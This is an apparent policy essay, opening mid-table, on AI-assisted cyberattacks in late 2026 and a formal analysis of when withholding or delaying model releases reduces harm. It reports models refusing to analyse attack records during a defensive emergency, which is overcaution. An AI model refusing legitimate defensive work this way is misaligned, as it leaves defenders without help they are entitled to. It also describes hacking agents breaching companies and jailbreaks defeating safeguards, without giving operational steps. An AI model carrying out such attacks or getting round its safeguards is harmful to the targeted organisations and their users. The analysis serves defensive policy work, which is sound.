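| From 25 September | About 100 companies breached | Confirmed | Known: DeepSeek and Claude Code |
| 16 to 18 October | Accounts at OpenCode, a coding platform, hijacked and their owners' money spent | Confirmed by the company | An agent, according to OpenCode's founder, but the model is unknown |
| From 17 October | Millions of attempts on PHP servers | Attempts, nearly all failed | Unknown |
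| By 28 October | 24 firewalls compromised through PHP | Reported | Unknown |
| By 30 October | Alpine Linux's GitLab server attacked | Success unclear | Unknown |

Arghire (2026), in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, treats the Alpine Linux case as exploitation, while The Hacker News (2026), in *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux's GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw*, describes an attempt, after which the volunteers rebuilt the server. They had already upgraded GitLab, but the flaw remained in separate software that GitLab depends on. Fadilpašić (2026), in *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw*, had already reported attacks on GitLab in mid-September, through another maximum-severity flaw or possibly the same one.

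According to Le Fil IA's summary, Microsoft attributed a compromise of the software company ConnectWise to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China. The group reportedly used ARTEX, an open framework for running hacking agents, against the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations, and in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours. This case is harder to assess than the others because such a framework needs a language model to direct it, and the summary does not identify one.

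In many of the month's other incidents, people assumed that AI was involved because of the timing. On 29 October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions, but thieves were stealing from exchanges long before language models were available. None of the incidents in the table has been publicly linked to GLM-5.3 or Mythos.

### Lambert's reassessment

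A few weeks before these events, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open-weight models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected more attacks but no sudden increase in risk.

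In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders his argument after October. He largely stands by it but admits to being nervous. He now thinks "fine" is too mild a word for the expensive and turbulent period that software companies face. He also notes that writing an exploit is only one step of an attack. A criminal with the Firefox exploit, for instance, must still get victims to visit a malicious website.

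*A year to fix security*, by the programmer jyn, argues that the cheap GLM-5.3 Flash means Project Glasswing is running out of time, because anyone can now run a dangerous hacking model without the usual refusals. In jyn's view, AI makes it possible to find and write the fixes in time, but the hard part is getting them to users. The PHP figures from 22 October support that last point.

Lambert's evidence is weaker than it looks. Epoch estimates that GLM-5.3 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its quiet release is little evidence of what releasing the stronger model would have done. Defenders had also spent almost five months repairing software before GLM-5.3 came out, which they could not have done before an open release in April. It may also be too early to judge. In the best-documented cases, capable groups took two to seven months to put a new product to serious use. GLM-5.3's weights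 came out around the end of August, so the same delay would put its first serious use between late October 2026 and late March 2027.

The October attacks do not disprove his view either, since the only campaign whose models are known used DeepSeek and a closed product. Open-weight models also helped some defenders. When an AI agent attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, safeguards stopped a closed model from helping with the defence. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which helped it fend off the attack.

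### Whether offenders are still slow

The forum studies found that ordinary offenders gained little from AI in hacking. The breaches of a hundred companies do not contradict this, because the two kinds of evidence concern different people. Hughes and colleagues studied open forums where beginners gather, while the reported October successes with PHP belong to a group linked to a state. Those successes fit the earlier finding that capable attackers adopt new tools within months. The skill of the person behind the 1,200-website campaign is unknown, but whatever it is, one person's campaign is not evidence of what thousands of forum members are doing.

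The models also differ. Most of the forum complaints date from when chatbots wrote code that users had to repair, whereas the September agents worked for weeks with little supervision. The older evidence was probably accurate for its time, but this difference makes it a weaker guide to the future.

The price may change behaviour most, because at $50 per break-in, attacks become worthwhile against companies that few skilled hackers would have spent a day on. If someone sold such agents as a service, as booters do with denial-of-service attacks, the spread lag could be short. The sign of this would be beginners on open forums buying these services and reporting that they work. Hughes and colleagues had found no such market for AI-run attacks by July, but their records end five weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

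## When withholding a model reduces harm

Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months, and capable offenders have taken two to seven months to put new products to serious use. Whether a developer should withhold a model depends on both figures and on how long defenders need, and a simple calculation combines the three.

### The calculation

Suppose a developer announces a model in month 0. If everyone gets it that day, offenders start doing harm with it in month L, where L is the operational lag. If the developer instead withholds the model for T months, and offenders can get a substitute in month S, the harm starts at the earlier of T + L and S + L. Withholding therefore postpones the harm by

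min{T + L, S + L} − L = min{T, S}.

L, the time offenders need to make use of a model, does not affect how long withholding it postpones the harm. With T = 6 and S = 4, withholding postpones the harm by four months whether L is one month or 18. Slow adoption alone is therefore not a reason to oppose withholding.

The speed of adoption starts to matter when defenders enter the calculation. Suppose they need P months from the announcement to prepare, and their preparation then stops the harm completely. If the harm runs at h units a month until then, withholding avoids

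h × min{min{T, S}, max{0, P − L}}.

With P = 6 and h = 10, withholding prevents no harm if L = 18, because defenders are ready a year before the first offence would have happened. If L = 1, offenders would have had five months against unprepared defenders. Withholding cuts this to one month and prevents 40 units of harm.

All these numbers are illustrative. The table changes one assumption at a time.

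| Change to the example | Harm avoided if L = 1 | Harm avoided if L = 18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 |
| Offenders already have a substitute (S = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| The substitute takes a year (S = 12) | 50 | 0 |
| The developer waits only two months (T = 2) | 20 | 0 |
| Defenders need only two months (P = 2) | 10 | 0 |
| Defenders need two years (P = 24) | 40 | 40 |
| Preparation stops only 70% of the harm | 40 | 12 |
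| Defenders can't start without access, and get it in month 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Defenders can't start without access, and get it in month 6 | −20 | 0 |

Even when offenders are slow to exploit a model, withholding it still prevents 40 units of harm if defenders are slower. The same is true if no defence ever works, which is roughly the case for fake nudes.

In the last row, withholding the model increases harm. Offenders get the substitute in month 4 and start in month 5, while defenders wait for the official release in month 6 and finish preparing in month 12. Defenders are therefore unprepared for seven months, compared with five if the developer had released the model immediately.

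The calculation also assumes that offenders start learning only when they get access. If so, even a two-year delay leaves L unchanged. But offenders may practise on weaker models in the meantime. If this practice cuts L from five months to two, a four-month delay in access postpones the harm by only one month. Defenders, too, may start preparing only after the first attacks, in which case the delay does not shorten the time they are unprepared.

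In reality, nobody knows S or P in advance. Commey treats both as random and derives the probability that the chosen defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which attackers obtain substitutes, and τ the length of the delay in years. In the paper's baseline, defenders take about five months on average and attackers about 13. A six-month delay then succeeds about 60% of the time, and even an endless one only 72%. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year delay succeeds 11% of the time, and extending it would barely help.

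### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask a similar question about publishing AI research, partly in response to the dispute over GPT-2. They consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which corresponds to S, and whether attackers can absorb and apply it, which corresponds to L. For defense, they also ask how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread, all of which affect P.

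One paper concludes that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. By the same reasoning, withholding a model would most hinder offenders who can operate it but have no substitute. State groups may be too capable to fall in this zone, and many beginners are not capable enough.

Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against copying the disclosure habits of computer security. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks and send the patch out automatically. Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Attackers using AI often exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as recognising a colleague by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively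 concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

The warning still applies well to fraud and fake images, but less well to hacking models, because people can patch the flaws those models find. However, quick patching is no longer a safe assumption, since only 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported by November 2026 had a known patch.

Landolt and colleagues reach a compatible result with a game-theoretic model. When attackers and defenders both move from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, attacks become about a quarter more frequent and defenders end up hardly better off. Giving Mythos Preview to defenders first makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than releasing it to everyone at once. In the model, the best head start is 84 days if there is one flaw to fix and 168 days if there are two. Anthropic waited nine weeks before releasing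 a public model of this class, which is shorter than either. But the best length depends on how much each day of delay costs the developer, which the researchers had to assume, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic released too soon.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes six steps for assessing this risk in open-weight models.

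1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake intimate images, since open models were easy to adapt and no good defence seemed likely soon. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left at least one step incomplete.

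The conclusion about images has held up. The conclusion about software flaws depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Cheap open-weight models that write working exploits now put both assumptions in doubt.

Marginal risk is close to zero when S = 0, as with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons. Other open-weight models, from DeepSeek and Moonshot, already did about as well, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have denied offenders little of the knowledge that test measures.

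The difficulty is that small additions accumulate, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. If each release raises the total risk by 5%, and developers consider 5% acceptable, the risk after 15 releases has grown by a factor of

1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that someone else will publish anyway. They want researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to do. If five developers had similar models, each could point to the other four and release immediately, although a joint delay would have kept the capability from malicious actors for much longer. This is a good reason to seek a common rule, but a developer that cannot influence its competitors will not delay malicious actors by waiting while the others release.

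Developers also rarely have the measurements the test requires. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare a new model with existing tools and closed models. It recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models and so have no substitute.

### The time adaptation takes

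Societal adaptation means reducing the damage that a widely available capability does. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides it into avoidance, defence and remedy, and uses targeted phishing as an example. A company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), train them to recognise fraudulent messages (defence), and plant false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot trust what he steals (remedy). In the calculation, avoidance lengthens L or prevents some offences, P measures defence, and remedy lowers h. Faster removal of fake images would therefore reduce the harm even when no defence works.

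Because training keeps getting cheaper, Bernardi and colleagues expect restrictions to become less feasible, and Toner favours limited delays combined with better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do. Forecasts can be as valuable as delay. In the example with L = 1, a warning three months before the announcement would let defenders finish in month 3, cutting the unprepared time from five months to two. Withholding the model as well would remove the remaining two months.

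Early access to a model may shorten P less than expected. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) divides the work of repairing software into finding possible flaws, checking them, showing that they matter, preparing a fix, and reviewing and shipping it. AI greatly reduces the effort needed for the early stages, but maintainers' time stays scarce. If finding flaws takes one month out of six, a model that finds them instantly reduces P only to five months. A large number of poor reports could even lengthen P.

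Governments could estimate P before a release. For chemical and biological attacks, the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) suggests counting stockpiled medicines, trained responders and emergency plans. Toner's examples of preparation include screening orders for synthetic DNA and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. These are large projects that would take far longer than a typical staged release, and she acknowledges that the time available may be too short.

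### What withholding costs

Defenders lose a tool whenever a developer withholds a model or a government forces it to. After the US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, more than 40 security specialists signed a protest letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), they argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, and they agreed with Anthropic that other models could do what had alarmed the government. The second claim weakens the first, because if the other models were good enough for attackers, defenders could use them too, and the loss was smaller than the letter suggests.

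Withholding a model's weights also hurts scientists. Kapoor and colleagues note that some research on how models work and how to make them safe requires the weights, and that researchers can't reproduce earlier results once developers retire the hosted models they used.

Withholding also concentrates power. *Open platforms beat power plays*, a letter in an AI newsletter, argues that the US government and Anthropic both showed in June that they could cut off others' access, and that companies and countries are now hurrying to secure access that nobody else can revoke. If they build their own models to do this, they will shorten S for the next restricted release. Commey adds that developers earn money from controlled access whether or not it improves security, so their preference for restriction is poor evidence that it is needed.

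A major advantage of hosted access is that the developer can reverse it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model will cause 10 units of harm a month, no substitute exists, and defenders need two years to stop the harm. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after three months of misuse, the expected harm is 0.2 × 30 = 6 units. If the developer releases the weights, the harm can continue for the full two years, and the expected harm is 0.2 × 240 = 48 units. The advantage disappears if the developer doesn't notice the misuse.

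Rare catastrophes can outweigh everything else. If each month of access carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 100,000 units, the expected loss is 100 units a month. A four-month postponement then avoids an expected loss of 400 units, ten times the saving in the main example. An estimate of L from ordinary crime does not help in assessing this risk. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten, so the decision depends heavily on how much caution a developer or government thinks appropriate.

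### Conditions for each kind of release

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions and found that each was best under some of them. Open weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of the combinations, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is best. Changing the range of assumptions from narrow to wide raised the share for controlled access from 7.7% to 32.3%.

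**Full withholding** costs society the model's legitimate uses. If these are worth b units a month, withholding is worthwhile when

h × min{min{T, S}, max{0, P − L}} > b × T.

In the example with L = 1, withholding is therefore worthwhile only if b is below 40 / 6 ≈ 6.7. The last two months bring only losses because offenders already have the substitute. Releasing the model in month 4 avoids the same harm and makes withholding worthwhile for any b below 10. A developer should therefore not withhold a model for longer than S. Full withholding makes most sense when no equivalent exists, misuse could be catastrophic, and defenders can prepare without the model, for instance by stockpiling medicines.

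Critics doubt that anyone can enforce such a restriction for long. Toner argues that enforcement would mean monitoring more and more people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although those weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck. This is a strong objection to withholding a model permanently, but not to delaying its release by a few months.

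**Vetted access** is better than full withholding if it speeds up defenders by more than any leak speeds up offenders. Suppose defenders need ten months to prepare without the model and six with it, and a leak gives offenders access after three months instead of four. If offenders attack one month after gaining access (L = 1), defenders are unprepared for two months under vetted access and five under full withholding.

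Vetting may favour the wrong defenders. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security teams in November 2026. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) welcomed the head start but objected that independent maintainers of the open-source software those teams' companies depend on were left to deal with flaws found by others' tools. An AI developer can partly meet this objection by giving maintainers access and paying for their time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) similarly proposes guaranteeing continued access for allied countries' security agencies and operators of essential services, even when a government restricts everyone else's.

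A technical alternative is to vary what the model can do for each user. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to train one model so that the developer could switch on its dangerous skills only for approved users. The researchers tested the method on models of up to 5 billion parameters, which are far smaller than Mythos.

**Release with safeguards** makes sense when the safeguards prevent more harm than they cause by obstructing defenders. In a simplified version of Commey's condition,

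δ × m > f × d,

where m is the harm from casual misuse, δ the share of it that safeguards prevent, d the value of defensive work, and f the share of that work they obstruct. With Commey's illustrative values of 62% for δ and 13% for f, safeguards are worthwhile unless the defensive work is worth almost five times as much as the misuse costs. Developers could measure both shares, but seldom publish them.

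Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues for wide hosted access with monitoring because defenders far outnumber attackers and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before release. He also expects attackers to avoid closed models because the developers watch for misuse. However, the offenders whose logs Cisco Talos found mostly used closed models, which contradicts that expectation. But if attackers do use hosted models, monitoring can detect more of their misuse, which supports his recommendation.

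However, safeguards can fail everywhere at once, because a reliable jailbreak gives offenders access on the day someone publishes it, whether or not defenders are ready. Safeguards can also block defenders in an emergency. Commercial models refused to analyse records of the attack on Hugging Face because the records contained real attack commands. Commey reports that Hugging Face now recommends that defenders keep a vetted model on their own servers for such cases.

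**Open release** is reasonable when offenders already have an equivalent or defenders have finished preparing, and when the worst plausible misuse is tolerable, because release cannot be reversed. If these conditions were not met, Commey's baseline suggests that open release would help casual offenders most, followed by ordinary defenders and then sophisticated attackers. Nearly all casual offenders would still lack a substitute after a year of restriction, compared with 50% of ordinary defenders and 39% of sophisticated attackers.

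Saxe wants American developers to release more open-weight models, partly because he thinks abandoning that market is risky. But a developer can judge an open release only by what people know how to do with the model at the time. Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make already released models much better at hacking, and by then the developer could not recall them.
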